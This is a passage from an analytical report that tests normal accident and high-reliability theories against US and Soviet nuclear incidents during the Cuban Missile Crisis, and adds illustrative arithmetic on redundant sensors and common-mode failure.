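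Schulman applies the model only where the technology is mature and well understood, the work repeats often enough to build up experience, and people agree on what counts as an error. Public dread of an accident must also be strong and lasting enough to support costly safety measures and firm regulation. Many high-reliability organizations can suspend service when conditions look unsafe. Schulman doubts that the model suits research laboratories or the response to a new virus, and he expects even existing high-reliability organizations to struggle as power, water and communications networks become more interdependent.

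Nuclear warning meets some of these conditions. The public dreads nuclear war, the equipment runs continuously, and officers have assessed thousands of detections, though none turned out to be an attack. Secrecy limits outside scrutiny, although two senators and Congress's auditors did investigate the false alerts of 1979 and 1980. The largest difference is the harm that a mistaken decision to stop can do. A sailor who halts landings unnecessarily delays some aircraft, and a controller who closes a sector delays some passengers. An officer who dismisses a missile warning reduces the risk of an inadvertent war, but if the attack is real, the president may lose the time needed to respond.

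## How can accidents that did not happen test the theories?

Nobody has started a nuclear war by mistake, and supporters of either theory can explain why. High-reliability theorists can credit good organization. Normal accident theorists can reply that system accidents are rare everywhere and that one has not yet caused a nuclear war.

The absence of accidental nuclear war is only weak evidence for choosing between the two theories. Suppose, for illustration, that normal accident theory implied a 1 in 100 chance of such a war each year, and high-reliability theory a 1 in 1,000 chance. The chance of 50 years without one would then be about 61 percent under the first theory and 95 percent under the second. Someone who began by thinking the theories equally likely should, after those 50 years, favor high-reliability theory by only about 3 to 2. The record is strong evidence against much higher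 risks, since a yearly risk of 1 in 10 would leave only a 0.5 percent chance of 50 years without an accidental nuclear war.

*Sagan (The origins of accidents)*, a set of Brazilian lecture slides on the first chapter of *The Limits of Safety*, lists Sagan's reasons for finding little reassurance in the safety record of nuclear weapons. Unprecedented events have happened throughout history, and only a few countries had held nuclear weapons, and for only about 50 years. Any estimate of the risk should also consider near catastrophes.

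Comparing accident rates across industries would not settle the matter either. In *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009) quote a footnote in which Perrow conceded that his chart might be circular, because he may have judged how complex and tightly coupled some systems were from a rough idea of how often they had accidents. If so, the accident rates of those systems cannot confirm the chart.

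Sagan therefore tested what each theory implies about the way organizations work, which a researcher can check without waiting for a war.

### Where the predictions differ

The two theories make different assumptions about organizations. *High reliability organizations* (2019) quotes Sagan's view that high-reliability theorists assumed organizations "can compensate for well-known human frailties" if people design and manage them properly. Such an organization has clear, stable goals and works hard to keep outsiders from interfering with those goals. Sagan linked normal accident theory to the "garbage can" model of decision-making, in which goals conflict, people only partly understand their own technology, and the decision-makers keep changing.

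UNIDIR reproduces Sagan's list of competing predictions, which comes down to five disagreements:

| | High-reliability theory | Normal accident theory |
|---|---|---|
| **Leaders' priorities** | Leaders put safety first. | Safety competes with other goals. |
| **Redundancy** | Backups and overlapping checks make a reliable system out of unreliable parts. | Backups often cause accidents, because they make the system harder to understand and encourage people to take risks. |
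| **Authority** | People close to a problem can respond quickly and flexibly. | Complexity requires local discretion, but tight coupling requires central control. |
| **Culture and training** | A strong culture and constant practice produce the right responses. | Military-style discipline conflicts with democratic values, and nobody can train for events that are unimagined, very dangerous or politically unacceptable. |
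| **Learning** | People learn from accidents by trial and error, with help from simulations. | People deny responsibility, report faults badly and rewrite history. |

The disagreements about redundancy and learning are the easiest to test, because investigators can often find out whether a backup prevented or caused a failure and whether the same fault came back. The dispute over discipline is partly about what a democracy should tolerate, and historical records can't settle that question. Some entries also don't fit the Berkeley researchers' views well. La Porte wanted organizations to strive equally for production and safety, and he and Consolini stressed that reliable organizations avoid learning their main task by trial and error.

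Sagan looked for situations in which the two theories make opposite predictions. He then searched the records of those operations for the safety problems that normal accident theory predicted. Two chapters of his book cover the Cuban Missile Crisis, one on weapons safety and one on intelligence and warning. Another uses the 1968 bomber crash near Thule to examine redundancy, and a fourth, "Learning by Trial and Terror", examines learning. He also used the 1973 nuclear alert to check whether the commands had corrected the problems of 1962.

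This method has an advantage over collecting frightening stories because it uses the theory to decide in advance where to look, and the records might have shown nothing there. But it cannot establish how often things went wrong. Commands that handled thousands of weapons over several decades would have had some failures under either theory, and Sagan had no complete count of the operations that went well. The Berkeley group, by contrast, had many successful landings on record but no count of the errors crews had caught.

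### Why US nuclear forces should have suited high-reliability theory

Sagan thought the US nuclear forces were an unusually favorable case for high-reliability theory. They had never had an accidental nuclear war or detonation, and national leaders gave high priority to preventing one. The commands had generous budgets and could isolate their members from civilian life, train them intensively and punish lapses. Normal accident theorists object that such discipline conflicts with democratic values, but this objection is much weaker when applied to an air force. Secrecy also favored high-reliability theory, because it made failures harder for a researcher to find.

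The favorable conditions make the test stricter for high-reliability theory than for normal accident theory. If Sagan had found few problems, normal accident theorists could have attributed that to the exceptional money and discipline. High-reliability theorists would find widespread problems much harder to explain, because few other organizations have these advantages.

Sagan used the same reasoning in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, his debate with the political scientist Kenneth Waltz about whether more countries should have the bomb. He called the United States "a tough test" of his pessimistic view of organizations because it had a highly professional military under strong civilian control. Problems that appeared there would probably be worse in newer nuclear states.

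The argument is strong if reliability depends mainly on money, discipline and leaders' attention, but weaker if it depends on some of the other conditions the Berkeley group described. Warning officers, unlike carrier crews, never get to practice on the real event, and secrecy kept most outside critics away from the nuclear commands. Even strict discipline can do harm if it discourages junior people from objecting. Failures in the nuclear forces therefore show that wealth and discipline are not enough, but they are weaker evidence about an organization with frequent practice and open reporting.

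### Interests, blame and secrecy

Perrow relied on public sources for his account of missile warning. Sagan worked in formerly classified archives and found incidents that the official histories had left out, including crashes of bombers carrying thermonuclear weapons. He concluded that political maneuvering and cover-ups had limited what anyone learned from such events.

The archives also led Sagan to extend the theory with what he called, in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, an "explicitly political dimension". Some leaders may care most about safety, while others want higher output, a larger unit or a promotion. According to UNIDIR, weapons scientists at Sandia National Laboratory proposed extra safety devices for nuclear warheads in the 1970s, but the Air Force resisted because it wanted to spend the money on new weapons.

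Conflicting interests can also explain why organizations add backups that do not help. After an accident, leaders need to be seen doing something, and an extra system may bring a unit more money, staff and independence. In investigations, leaders have an incentive to blame a junior operator, because this clears the leaders and firing someone usually costs less than changing a dangerous procedure. Operators know this, so they keep quiet about mistakes when they can. Sagan thought a strong shared culture could make matters worse by encouraging members to protect the organization's reputation and dismiss critics.

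Perrow welcomed the addition. Princeton University Press's page for *Limits of Safety* quotes him as saying that Sagan had brought the theory of accidents "much closer to maturity".

The political argument that organizations hide their failures makes normal accident theory harder to refute. Its supporters can count many incidents as confirmation and suspect a cover-up if investigators find none. That suspicion deserves weight only if there is independent evidence of concealment, such as conflicting records of the same event in two commands' files.

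It also complicates Sagan's main conclusion. In a passage that Milan reproduces, Sagan attributed the problems to "the inherent limits of organizational safety" rather than to incompetent organizations. Some of the behavior he described does not look inherent. A government could protect people who report mistakes, or give investigations to an agency with no stake in the result. Such reforms might fail, but the claim that they would fail needs separate evidence.

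### Two ways to read a near miss

Sagan saw that his evidence contained what he called a Catch-22. Something had stopped each near miss from becoming an accident, so the more near misses he found, the more often high-reliability theorists could say that the safeguards had worked. Leveson and colleagues made the same point about his finished book. Readers could take it as proof of how lucky the world had been or of how well defended the system was, and the researchers knew of no systematic way to decide which reading was right.

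The same problem arises at airports, where the data are better. Claims Journal's *Airlines Learn From Accident Close Calls, Room for Improvement Still Needed* (2015) describes a month of ground surveillance at four airports, none of which had a taxiway collision between two aircraft. But at John F. Kennedy International Airport, aircraft came within three seconds of a possible collision eight times in 148,883 interactions. This record can be read as reassuring, at about one close call in 18,600 interactions, or as worrying, at about two a week.

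A string of near misses can mislead people into thinking either that an accident is overdue or that the next failure will also stop short of an accident. AIHA's *Interpreting near misses*, from an association of workplace safety professionals, describes both errors as versions of the gambler's fallacy. Neither conclusion follows from the number of near misses alone, because the reasons each one ended safely also matter.

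Sagan addressed this problem by asking what had prevented disaster. He gave much of the credit to individual common sense, people outside the organization and luck, and argued that these did not count as successes for high-reliability theory. A later essay on the book largely accepts this reading of the Cuban crisis, but argues that the nuclear version of normal accident theory will always be speculative because only an accidental nuclear war could confirm it, and there might be no survivors to observe it. This is true of the theory's final prediction, but an accidental detonation that did not lead to war would provide some evidence, and the claims about redundancy and learning could be shown to be false without any explosion.

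In a passage that UNIDIR quotes, Sagan also argued that the burden of proof should shift to people who expect safe management to continue indefinitely, and that they should have to make their case without appealing to "a perfect safety record that never really existed". This may well be a sensible judgment about how to act when a mistake could be catastrophic, but it is not evidence for normal accident theory.

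### Four questions for judging an incident

Four questions help to decide which theory an incident supports. They are this report's own, not Sagan's:

1. Was the barrier that held designed or lucky?
2. How many other barriers remained?
3. Would the barrier have held in a worse crisis?
4. Did people report the fault and fix it?

US aviation officials already record whether chance or pilot action prevented a midair collision. The Bureau of Transportation Statistics' *Number of Pilot-Reported Near Midair Collisions (NMAC) by Degree of Hazard* separates "critical" cases, in which chance prevented a collision, from "potential" ones, in which the aircraft would probably have collided if neither pilot had acted. Pilots reported 454 near collisions in 1990, of which officials classed 74 as critical, 266 as potential and the rest as no hazard. Chance therefore prevented a collision in more than a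 fifth of the cases classed as critical or potential. A gap of less than 100 feet normally counts as critical.

Nuclear incidents offer no such measure, and human judgment is especially hard to classify. Sagan tended to treat an individual's good sense as outside the system, whereas high-reliability theorists might credit it to careful selection and training. A reasonable test is whether the organization had prepared and authorized people to act that way, and whether another officer on the same shift would probably have done the same. If the outcome depended on who was on duty, it was closer to luck.

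The fewer barriers that remained, the closer an incident came to disaster. At Goldsboro in 1961, according to UNIDIR, a single low-voltage switch kept one bomb from detonating after all its other safety systems had failed. A radar operator's mistake is much less alarming if a second sensor, a telephone conference and the president could all still catch it. But several barriers should count as one if the same cause could defeat them all.

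Whether a barrier would have held in a worse crisis is the most speculative question, because that crisis did not happen. Researchers can still identify what the barrier depended on. When radar echoes from the moon looked like a Soviet attack in 1960, NORAD doubted the warning partly because Khrushchev was in New York. Nobody had planned his visit as a safeguard, and in a confrontation he would probably have been in Moscow. Other barriers, such as a second kind of sensor, depend much less on politics, although officers may have less time to consult them in a crisis.

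The last question is whether high-reliability theory meets its own standards. *Categorizing errors in high‐reliability organizations* treats near misses as early warnings that let an organization correct a weakness without first having an accident. The number of reports is a poor measure of whether this happens, because a rise may mean that operations have become more dangerous or that people have become more willing to speak up. Tamuz (2004), in *Understanding Accident Precursors*, warns that people report less when their reports are used for discipline as well as learning. The US aviation reporting system therefore keeps names confidential and gives pilots limited immunity.

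Even good reporting does not guarantee that a problem will be fixed. Analysts at that system noticed that skilled pilots following Boeing 757s at the prescribed distance were almost losing control in the turbulence behind the planes. According to Tamuz, the information did not reach the officials who could change the rules, and nobody acted until the turbulence had caused several accidents.

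## What went wrong during the Cuban Missile Crisis, and which theory does it support?

On 14 October 1962 a US spy plane photographed Soviet troops setting up nuclear missiles in Cuba. On 22 October President Kennedy announced a naval blockade of the island and said the United States would answer any nuclear missile fired from Cuba at a country in the Western Hemisphere with "a full retaliatory response" against the Soviet Union. US forces went to DEFCON 3 that day, and Strategic Air Command went to DEFCON 2 on 24 October. Khrushchev agreed to remove the missiles on 28 October.

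Sagan found that many things went wrong in the US forces during the two-week crisis. The failures look much more like those normal accident theorists predict than what high-reliability theorists would expect from such rich and disciplined commands. The clearest example of an unforeseen interaction was a false alert at a radar in New Jersey, but an encounter with a Soviet submarine, which became public only after Sagan's book appeared, probably came closer to nuclear use.

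### The radars that faced Cuba

The BMEWS radars faced north, so the United States had nothing in place to detect a missile launched from Cuba. In an operation called Falling Leaves, Air Defense Command, which ran the country's radars and fighter interceptors, hurriedly turned three existing radars toward the island. The radars were at Moorestown in New Jersey, Laredo in Texas and Thomasville in Alabama, and planners wanted their coverage to overlap so that one could confirm another's warning. *The Role of the Morristown NJ Radar Station* (Kelly, 2012) reproduces much of what Sagan wrote about the operation.

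The Moorestown radar was ready on 24 October, but the one at Laredo was not ready until the 28th. *The Air Defense Command in the Cuban Crisis*, an official history by McMullen, Volan and colleagues, describes how technicians converted the Thomasville radar with equipment from stations in Pennsylvania and Virginia. The missile-warning team took it over before dawn on 30 October, after Khrushchev had backed down.

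Moorestown therefore worked alone through the worst of the crisis. On the afternoon of 26 October the Air Force test-fired a Titan II missile from Florida toward the South Atlantic without telling the radar's operators. The operators expected to have at most about five minutes between detecting a missile from Cuba and its impact, and it took them a few tense minutes to see that this one was heading southeast, away from the United States. Pentagon officials had already postponed one test launch from Florida because it might have alarmed Soviet and Cuban forces, but they had not considered how such a launch would look on their own new radar.

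A colonel flew to Florida to arrange advance notice of missile tests, and by the next day the test center had changed its procedure. Sagan counted this as good news as well as bad, because Moorestown had distinguished a friendly missile from a hostile one without help from a second radar, and officers had corrected the fault almost at once.

Two days later the same radar produced a much more serious false alert. According to a list of incidents from the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation, an anti-nuclear group, which follows Sagan's account, the operators were running a test tape that simulated a missile launch from Cuba just before 9 a.m. on 28 October when a satellite came over the horizon. They became confused and told NORAD by voice line that a missile would land 18 miles west of Tampa, Florida, at 9:02. The warning went out to all of NORAD. Nobody reported an explosion at 9:02, and staff at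 Moorestown then explained the mistake.

Either signal alone would probably have caused little trouble. Operators who know that a tape is running can discount a simulated missile, and another facility normally told them when to expect satellites. But commanders had given that facility other work for the duration of the crisis. Readings from a second radar, at Laredo, could have contradicted Moorestown's, but it came into service only later that day. The tape and the satellite were connected only because the same few people were watching for both. Similarly, the torn oil tank and the hot engine on Perrow's tanker were connected because they were side by side.

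The false alert required four conditions at once, which were a test in progress, a satellite overhead, no notice of the satellite and no second radar. Suppose, for illustration, that each had a 1 in 10 chance of occurring on any morning. If they were independent, all four would coincide about once in 10,000 mornings. But the crisis had made the last two certain, which raises the chance to 1 in 100. An engineer who assumed independence would have underestimated the chance by a factor of 100 during the crisis, when a false alert mattered most.

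High-reliability theorists can answer that this was bad practice and could have been avoided. A simple rule against running simulated attacks on equipment that is watching for real ones would have prevented this combination of events, but it might not have prevented others. The rule that officers had made after the Titan launch was also sensible, but it covered only missiles, not satellites.

The alert ended because the predicted time of impact passed without an explosion. Waiting for the impact time is a reliable check if leaders do wait, and on 28 October they had little choice. Five minutes was hardly enough to reach Kennedy, let alone to assess a single doubtful track and order a strike. Tight coupling made the error harder to correct, but it also left people too little time to act on it. A false track from the Soviet Union, with a flight time of half an hour, would have given them time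 to correct the error but also time to act on it.

At 5:26 that afternoon, operators at Laredo, which had just come into service, mistook a satellite for two possible missiles over Georgia. NORAD staff thought the call came from Moorestown, a site they trusted more, and Moorestown did not correct them. By the time the report reached NORAD's commander, no missile had landed, and the warning carried little weight.

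According to Sagan, the after-action reports on Falling Leaves recorded no serious false warnings and recommended setting the system up again in any future crisis. But he found at least three false warnings in the radar crews' logbooks, unit histories and interviews. McMullen and colleagues, who wrote too soon after the crisis to attempt an assessment, mention none in their pages on the operation. NORAD's own history of the second half of 1962 devotes six of its 88 pages to the crisis, according to the American Historical Association. These omissions do not prove concealment, because officers may have thought the false alerts too brief to matter. But a researcher who relied on the official reports would have counted Falling Leaves as evidence for high-reliability theory.

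### A test launch and an improvised alert

When US forces went to DEFCON 3, crews at Vandenberg Air Force Base in California started fitting nuclear warheads to intercontinental missiles. They left the test nose cone on one Atlas missile scheduled for a flight that week, and launched it over the Pacific at four in the morning on 26 October. Officials in Washington gave no further order for the launch and did not know about it, although they were closely watching the readiness of the Soviet missiles in Cuba. *Organizations, Accidents, and Nuclear Weapons* (2010), an essay by the arms control analyst Michael Krepon on Arms Control Wonk, reproduces Sagan's account.

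Nothing broke down at Vandenberg. The crew followed an approved schedule, but nobody had connected it with the alert. The danger was how the launch might look to Moscow. An observer who knew that warheads were being fitted to missiles at Vandenberg could not have known that this one carried none. However, Krepon points out that the Soviet Union had no warning satellites in orbit in 1962. It is unknown whether anyone there noticed the launch, so the claim that it was dangerous depends on an assumption about Soviet intelligence. The basic facts are fairly well established, although the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation calls the missile a Titan.

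The work at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana was more deliberate. Its missile wing was receiving the first Minuteman missiles and accepted ten before the contractors had finished their tests. The designers had required launch commands from two separate underground control centers, but only one was ready. According to *Building Malmstrom's Minuteman Missile Fields in Central Montana, 1960-1963*, by the base historian Troy Hallsell (2021), the wing's commander, Colonel Burton Andrus, got around this by having airmen wire the critical part of a second launch unit into the finished center. A double crew could then turn four keys in the same room.

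SAC asked engineers to check whether the missiles might launch by accident. The missiles passed the inspection, but SAC still had crews disconnect the explosive charges that opened the heavy steel silo lids and lock the lids shut. A missile that ignited by mistake would then explode in its silo. If a real launch order came, a maintenance team would have to reconnect the charges and get away quickly.

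Accounts disagree about how much protection remained. The Nuclear Age Peace Foundation states that there were no guards to move the launch equipment and codes separately, so crews put everything in the silo, and a single operator could have fired an armed missile. That is hard to reconcile with Hallsell's description of four keys and locked lids, though practice may have changed from day to day as technicians took missiles off alert to repair defects.

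Even the date the first missile went on alert is uncertain. *Missile Crisis spurs untested ICBM usage* (Hallsell, 2022) puts it at 3:07 p.m. on 27 October. *Malmstrom remembers Cuban missile crisis* (Wright, 2003), another official account, gives 6:16 p.m., apparently three days earlier. *Appendix 3.4 Wing I and 564 SMS Chronology* (University of Arkansas Press, 2016) also gives 27 October, but describes the missile's condition as closer to "emergency combat status than true alert".

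Andrus admitted he was nervous, because 99 percent certainty was not enough when the risk was a world war. He was also proud of the work, and had been in SAC long enough to believe there was no weapon system that "professional airmen could not outsmart". The Berkeley researchers admired that kind of resourcefulness on aircraft carriers. At Malmstrom, the airmen used it to bypass a safeguard against unauthorized launch, which SAC replaced with a cruder one.

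### Interceptors with nuclear missiles

Around midnight on 25 October, a guard at an air defense center in Duluth, Minnesota, saw a figure climbing the fence. The guard shot at it and set off the sabotage alarm, which triggered alarms at other bases in the region. The alarm at Volk Field in Wisconsin was miswired, so instead of a sabotage warning, pilots heard the klaxon ordering them to take off in interceptors carrying nuclear air-to-air missiles. They knew there would be no practice drills during DEFCON 3, so they believed a war had started.

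Sagan told the rest of the story in Racket's *The Duluth, Minnesota, Bear That Could've Started Nuclear War*. A commander at Volk Field telephoned Duluth to confirm the attack, learned there was none, and drove onto the runway with lights flashing to stop the aircraft. The intruder was a bear. Sagan says the pilots had started their engines, while the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation says the aircraft were already moving down the runway. The two accounts differ by perhaps a minute in how close the aircraft came to taking off.

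The interceptors defended US airspace against bombers and could not have attacked the Soviet Union. No Soviet bombers were there. If the interceptors had taken off, the risk was that a pilot who believed war had begun would crash with a nuclear weapon aboard or fire one at an American aircraft. The pilots would have had radios and been under ground control, so there would still have been a fair chance of calling them back.

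Air Force pilot Charles Maultsby's flight was more dangerous. On the night of 26 October, he flew a U-2 from Alaska toward the North Pole to collect radioactive particles from Soviet nuclear tests. The mission had nothing to do with Cuba, and nobody had cancelled it. Near the Pole, a pilot could check his position only with a sextant, and the aurora interfered with the readings. Maultsby strayed over the Chukotka peninsula in eastern Siberia, and Soviet MiG fighters took off with orders to shoot him down.

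Controllers told Maultsby to fly due east. The U-2 ran out of fuel over Siberia and began a long glide toward Alaska. American F-102 interceptors went up to escort it and keep the MiGs out of US airspace. According to the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation, the F-102s carried nuclear missiles, and each pilot could have fired them at his own discretion. The MiGs did not bring down the U-2, and the two groups of fighters never met.

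A U-2 had also strayed into Soviet airspace in August, and during the crisis pilots had orders to stay at least 100 miles away. Following that order depended on pilots knowing where they were. A B-52 carrying nuclear weapons had made a similar mistake in August, coming within 300 miles of Soviet airspace near Wrangel Island. Strategic Air Command decided to switch to a less provocative route, but it had not issued the new orders by October, and its bombers flew the old route around the clock throughout the crisis. These cases are poor evidence of learning, because the commands had noticed both problems two months earlier.

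### The submarine B-59

Four Soviet diesel submarines left the Kola Bay for Cuba on 1 October, each carrying one nuclear torpedo that the US Navy did not know about. According to the National Security Archive (2012), the captains had oral instructions to use these torpedoes if an American attack pierced the hull.

On 24 October the US Navy set out a procedure for making submarines surface: ships would drop four or five harmless explosive charges, and a submarine that heard them should come up heading east. The State Department sent the procedure to the Soviet Foreign Ministry, but the submarine captains later said they never received it. John Peterson, a Navy officer who took part in the hunt for B-59, acknowledged that the charges might have sounded very different to the sailors below. Those sailors were also in a bad state after weeks of tropical heat in boats not designed for it.

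B-59 surfaced on the night of 27 October because its batteries were exhausted. Its captain, Valentin Savitsky, climbed to the conning tower with Vasili Arkhipov, the chief of staff of the submarine brigade. The National Security Archive (2022) published the first English translation of Arkhipov's only public account, a 1997 talk. Arkhipov described aircraft passing 20 to 30 meters overhead, searchlights, and cannon fire around the submarine. He said the captain was blinded and could not understand what was happening. The captain might have dived at once, he said, believing that the submarine was under attack, and in a war he could use his weapons. Arkhipov did not say that Savitsky had tried to do this, and he claimed no part in calming him.

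Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another of the four submarines, went much further in a 2012 interview. In his version, Savitsky thought war had begun, ordered an urgent dive and called for the nuclear torpedo. Savitsky could not get down the narrow stairway quickly because a signaling officer and his equipment were in the way. Arkhipov, still on the tower, saw that the Americans were signaling rather than attacking, and called Savitsky back. The order never reached the officer in charge of the torpedo.

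No one who confirms the order saw the exchange on the tower. Vadim Orlov, who ran B-59's radio intercept unit and first made the story public, was elsewhere on board, and Ketov was on another submarine. Arkhipov was there but had a motive to say little, since he regarded the story as part of a campaign to defame the Soviet military. The archive's researchers reasonably interpret his talk as implicit confirmation, but they have to infer this from a hypothetical and from what he left out.

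The best-known version of the story is the least certain. The story spread after a 2002 conference in Havana, where the archive's director, Thomas Blanton, said that "a guy named Arkhipov saved the world", as Lawrence Journal-World's *Papers* reported. Krepon's essay, like many retellings, has three officers voting on whether to fire, but Ketov's account includes no vote. Savitsky probably did at least call for the torpedo, because several crew members recalled it and the commanders had strong reason to deny it. Savranskaya (2005), in *New sources on the role of Soviet submarines*, concluded that conditions might have led Soviet captains to consider using nuclear torpedoes more than once.

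### The claim about Okinawa

The Intercept's *How One Air Force Captain Saved the World From Accidental Nuclear War* (2015) sets out a claim by John Bordne, a US Air Force veteran who served on the Japanese island of Okinawa, where the United States kept nuclear cruise missiles. Bordne says that on 28 October his crew received a routine radio message containing a code. All three parts of the code matched those the crew held, which meant that they should launch. Captain William Bassett, the senior officer on the shift, was responsible for 32 missiles. He hesitated because a launch order should come only at DEFCON 1.

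A lieutenant decided that Bassett had no authority to stop the launch and told his own crew to fire their four missiles. Bassett threatened to have the lieutenant shot, then telephoned the major who had sent the message. The major realized the mistake and cancelled the order. According to Bordne, the major later faced a court martial.

Bassett died in 2011. By 2015 Bordne was the only participant willing to speak on the record, although another veteran had confirmed the story anonymously to a Japanese news outlet, and Bruce Blair found it credible. Researchers had requested the unit's history and any court martial records but had not received them. Other veterans of the Okinawa missile units have since publicly rejected the story. Bordne's account also fits poorly with better evidence on one point, because it puts the crew at DEFCON 2, which was SAC's alert level, and these missiles did not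 belong to SAC. The claim deserves investigation, but it should not count for either theory until someone finds a supporting document.

The British astronomer Bernard Lovell wrote in 1968 that a Soviet spacecraft had exploded in orbit during the crisis and led the United States to suspect a massive missile attack. The spacecraft did explode, on 24 October, but the American reaction is unconfirmed. The Nuclear Age Peace Foundation notes that NORAD's logs for those dates were still classified.

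### Two readings of the crisis

The four questions give different answers for the six better-documented incidents:

| | What held, and was it designed? | What other barriers remained? | Would it have held in a worse crisis? | Did people report and fix the fault? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Volk Field** | A telephone call and a car on the runway, mostly one officer's initiative | Radio recall, and the lack of any Soviet bombers to attack | Less likely if the telephone lines had been busy or down | Uncertain; a faulty klaxon sent bomber crews to their aircraft in Michigan during the 1973 alert |
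| **Vandenberg** | Nothing had to hold; any safety came from Soviet inattention or restraint | The missile carried no warhead and flew over the Pacific | Doubtful if Soviet leaders had been watching for a first launch | Florida's test center changed its notices the next day, for a different launch |
| **Malmstrom** | Locked silo lids, a deliberate safeguard | Four keys, though accounts conflict | No, because crews would have unlocked the lids to prepare for war | Technicians repaired defects as they found them |
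| **Maultsby's U-2** | The fighters failed to meet, which was luck | The judgment of each pilot | Doubtful | A similar error in August had led to a 100-mile limit, which failed |
| **Moorestown** | The time of impact passed; nobody had planned to depend on that | NORAD's commander and the president, but no second radar | Probably, unless something else had exploded | Moorestown explained the error, but a satellite fooled Laredo that afternoon |
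| **B-59** | Arkhipov's presence and a blocked stairway, mostly luck | The torpedo officer had not received the order | Doubtful if American fire had hit the submarine | The commanders kept it secret for almost 40 years |

Normal accident theorists can point out that very few of these failures began with a broken part. A sabotage alarm, a safety measure, nearly launched armed interceptors. A radar test helped produce a false warning of attack. At Malmstrom, officers who wanted the missiles ready bypassed the two-center rule. In each case people were trying to make the forces safer or more ready, and the harm came from how one measure affected another.

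The leaders also controlled less than they thought. General Lauris Norstad, NATO's commander, had agreed with the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, not to put the alliance on alert, because that might provoke Moscow. Several subordinate commanders still raised alert levels at bases in West Germany, Italy, Turkey and Britain. The head of Britain's Bomber Command brought its nuclear forces to 15 minutes' readiness without authority from Macmillan or the defence minister. Soviet intelligence could easily have mistaken these moves for coordinated preparation for war.

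McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, judged the risk of nuclear war "small, given the prudence and unchallenged final control of the two leaders". High-reliability theorists can support this view with several examples. Operators at Moorestown kept watching the Titan until they knew where it was going, the commander at Volk Field checked before letting the aircraft go, and SAC ordered an inspection at Malmstrom and then added a safeguard the inspection had not required. SAC's bombers also flew some 20 million miles on airborne alert around the time of the crisis without a reported accident. Given that volume of work, a handful of errors that people caught within minutes may look like a respectable record.

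Another defense of high-reliability theory is that much of this activity fell outside its scope. The Berkeley researchers studied experienced crews who repeated a familiar task with equipment they understood. Moorestown's crew had been watching Cuba for only four days, and Malmstrom's maintenance crew had never seen a live nuclear warhead. Failures under those conditions are weak evidence against the theory as its founders stated it.

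But this defense is a large concession. People are most likely to believe a false alert during a crisis, which is also when commanders open untested radars, reassign the people who track satellites and put half-finished missiles on alert. If high reliability depends on stable, well-rehearsed work, a severe crisis can remove it when it matters most. On the whole, the October incidents support normal accident theory on how failures arise and how leaders lose track of their own forces. They support high-reliability theory on how often trained people catch such failures, although the outcomes at Volk Field and on B-59 depended heavily on who was there.

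### Which incidents could have led to nuclear use?

The submarine B-59 is the most plausible case. It carried a nuclear weapon, and its captain, Savitsky, could believe he was under attack and had no quick way to ask Moscow. If the accounts of his order are right, a few people's actions over a few minutes kept a misunderstanding from leading to an attack on American ships.

If the MiGs had reached the F-102s during Maultsby's flight, an American pilot could have fired a nuclear missile to protect the U-2 without asking anyone. Soviet commanders might also have mistaken the U-2 for a bomber or a reconnaissance flight before a strike, but a single aircraft would have been weak grounds for starting a war.

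Nuclear use was much less likely in the other cases. Moorestown reported a single missile that would land before anyone could respond, and once it failed to land, there was nothing to retaliate for, even under Kennedy's announced policy. At Volk Field, the most likely disaster was a crash or an attack on a friendly aircraft. The locked lids at Malmstrom made an unauthorized launch very difficult, although a missile exploding in its silo would have been a grave accident. The Atlas from Vandenberg could have contributed to a nuclear war only if the Soviet Union had misread the launch, and it had poor means of detecting it. If Bordne's story is true, Okinawa was more dangerous than any of these, because men with working missiles had orders to fire that appeared valid.

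Sagan thought that a single nuclear explosion in October 1962 would probably have led to general war, because the confusion after it would have caused further mistakes. Podvig argues in *False alarms and incidents* (2025), a study of Soviet nuclear operations, that an accidental detonation would in most cases probably not have led to nuclear escalation. His view is persuasive for a weapon that explodes at its own base in peacetime, when the government that owns it can see what happened. It is much less persuasive for a torpedo that destroys American ships during a blockade, because Washington would have had no reason to think the attack was a mistake.

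## Do extra sensors and safeguards make false alerts less dangerous?

When the Moorestown radar reported a missile heading for Tampa in October 1962, no second radar was working to check the report. The obvious remedy is redundancy, meaning extra parts, people or checks that keep a system working when one of them fails. The two theories differ on how much redundancy helps. The answer depends largely on whether an extra check is independent of the others and whether it creates a new hazard.

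### The arithmetic of a second sensor

Suppose two sensors each give a false alert on one day in 1,000. If they are independent, both will give one on the same day only once in a million days.

Now suppose that 5 percent of each sensor's false alerts come from a cause that affects both, such as a shared computer. The chance of a joint false alert on any day is then 0.05 × 0.001 + (0.95 × 0.001)², or about 51 in a million. A third sensor exposed to the same cause would hardly help, because the shared cause produces 50 of those 51. Engineers use the term "common-mode failure" when one cause defeats several supposedly independent safeguards at once.

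Requiring the sensors to agree also makes it easier to miss a real attack. If each sensor misses 1 percent of attacks, independently of the others, the possible rules compare as follows:

| Rule for raising an alarm | False alerts per million days, independent sensors | False alerts per million days, 5% shared cause | Real attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| **One sensor only** | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1% |
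| **Both of two must agree** | 1 | 51 | 1.99% |
| **Either of two is enough** | 1,999 | 1,949 | 0.01% |
| **Two of three must agree** | 3 | 53 | 0.03% |

The last row is the best case for redundancy, because a third sensor reduces both kinds of error. Even with a shared cause, two-out-of-three voting produces about one-nineteenth as many false alerts as a single sensor.

But the false alerts that remain are more convincing. If the chance of an attack on any day is 1 in 100,000, the illustrative figure used earlier, and two sensors agree that one is under way, an officer who believes the sensors are independent should put the chance of a real attack at about 91 percent. With the 5 percent shared cause, the right figure is about 16 percent, so an officer who overlooks that cause will be far too confident that the attack is real.

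The 5 percent figure is only an illustration, and real values are hard to find. When NASA engineers estimated the benefit of parallel communication lines on a spacecraft, they used rates of shared failure from the nuclear power industry because they had too little launch data.

### The bomber over Thule

On the night of 24 November 1961, SAC headquarters lost contact with both the warning radar at Thule and NORAD. According to the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation, SAC's commander, General Thomas Power, could think of two explanations: enemy action, or the simultaneous failure of communication routes he believed were separate. SAC alerted its bases, and bomber crews started their engines. But the crew of a B-52 circling near Thule radioed the station and confirmed that nobody had attacked it.

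All the supposedly separate routes ran through one relay station in Colorado, where a motor had overheated. The Union of Concerned Scientists blames a single AT&T switch and says the company had assured the government it was providing redundant circuits. The bomber still worked as a backup because its radio did not depend on the Colorado station.

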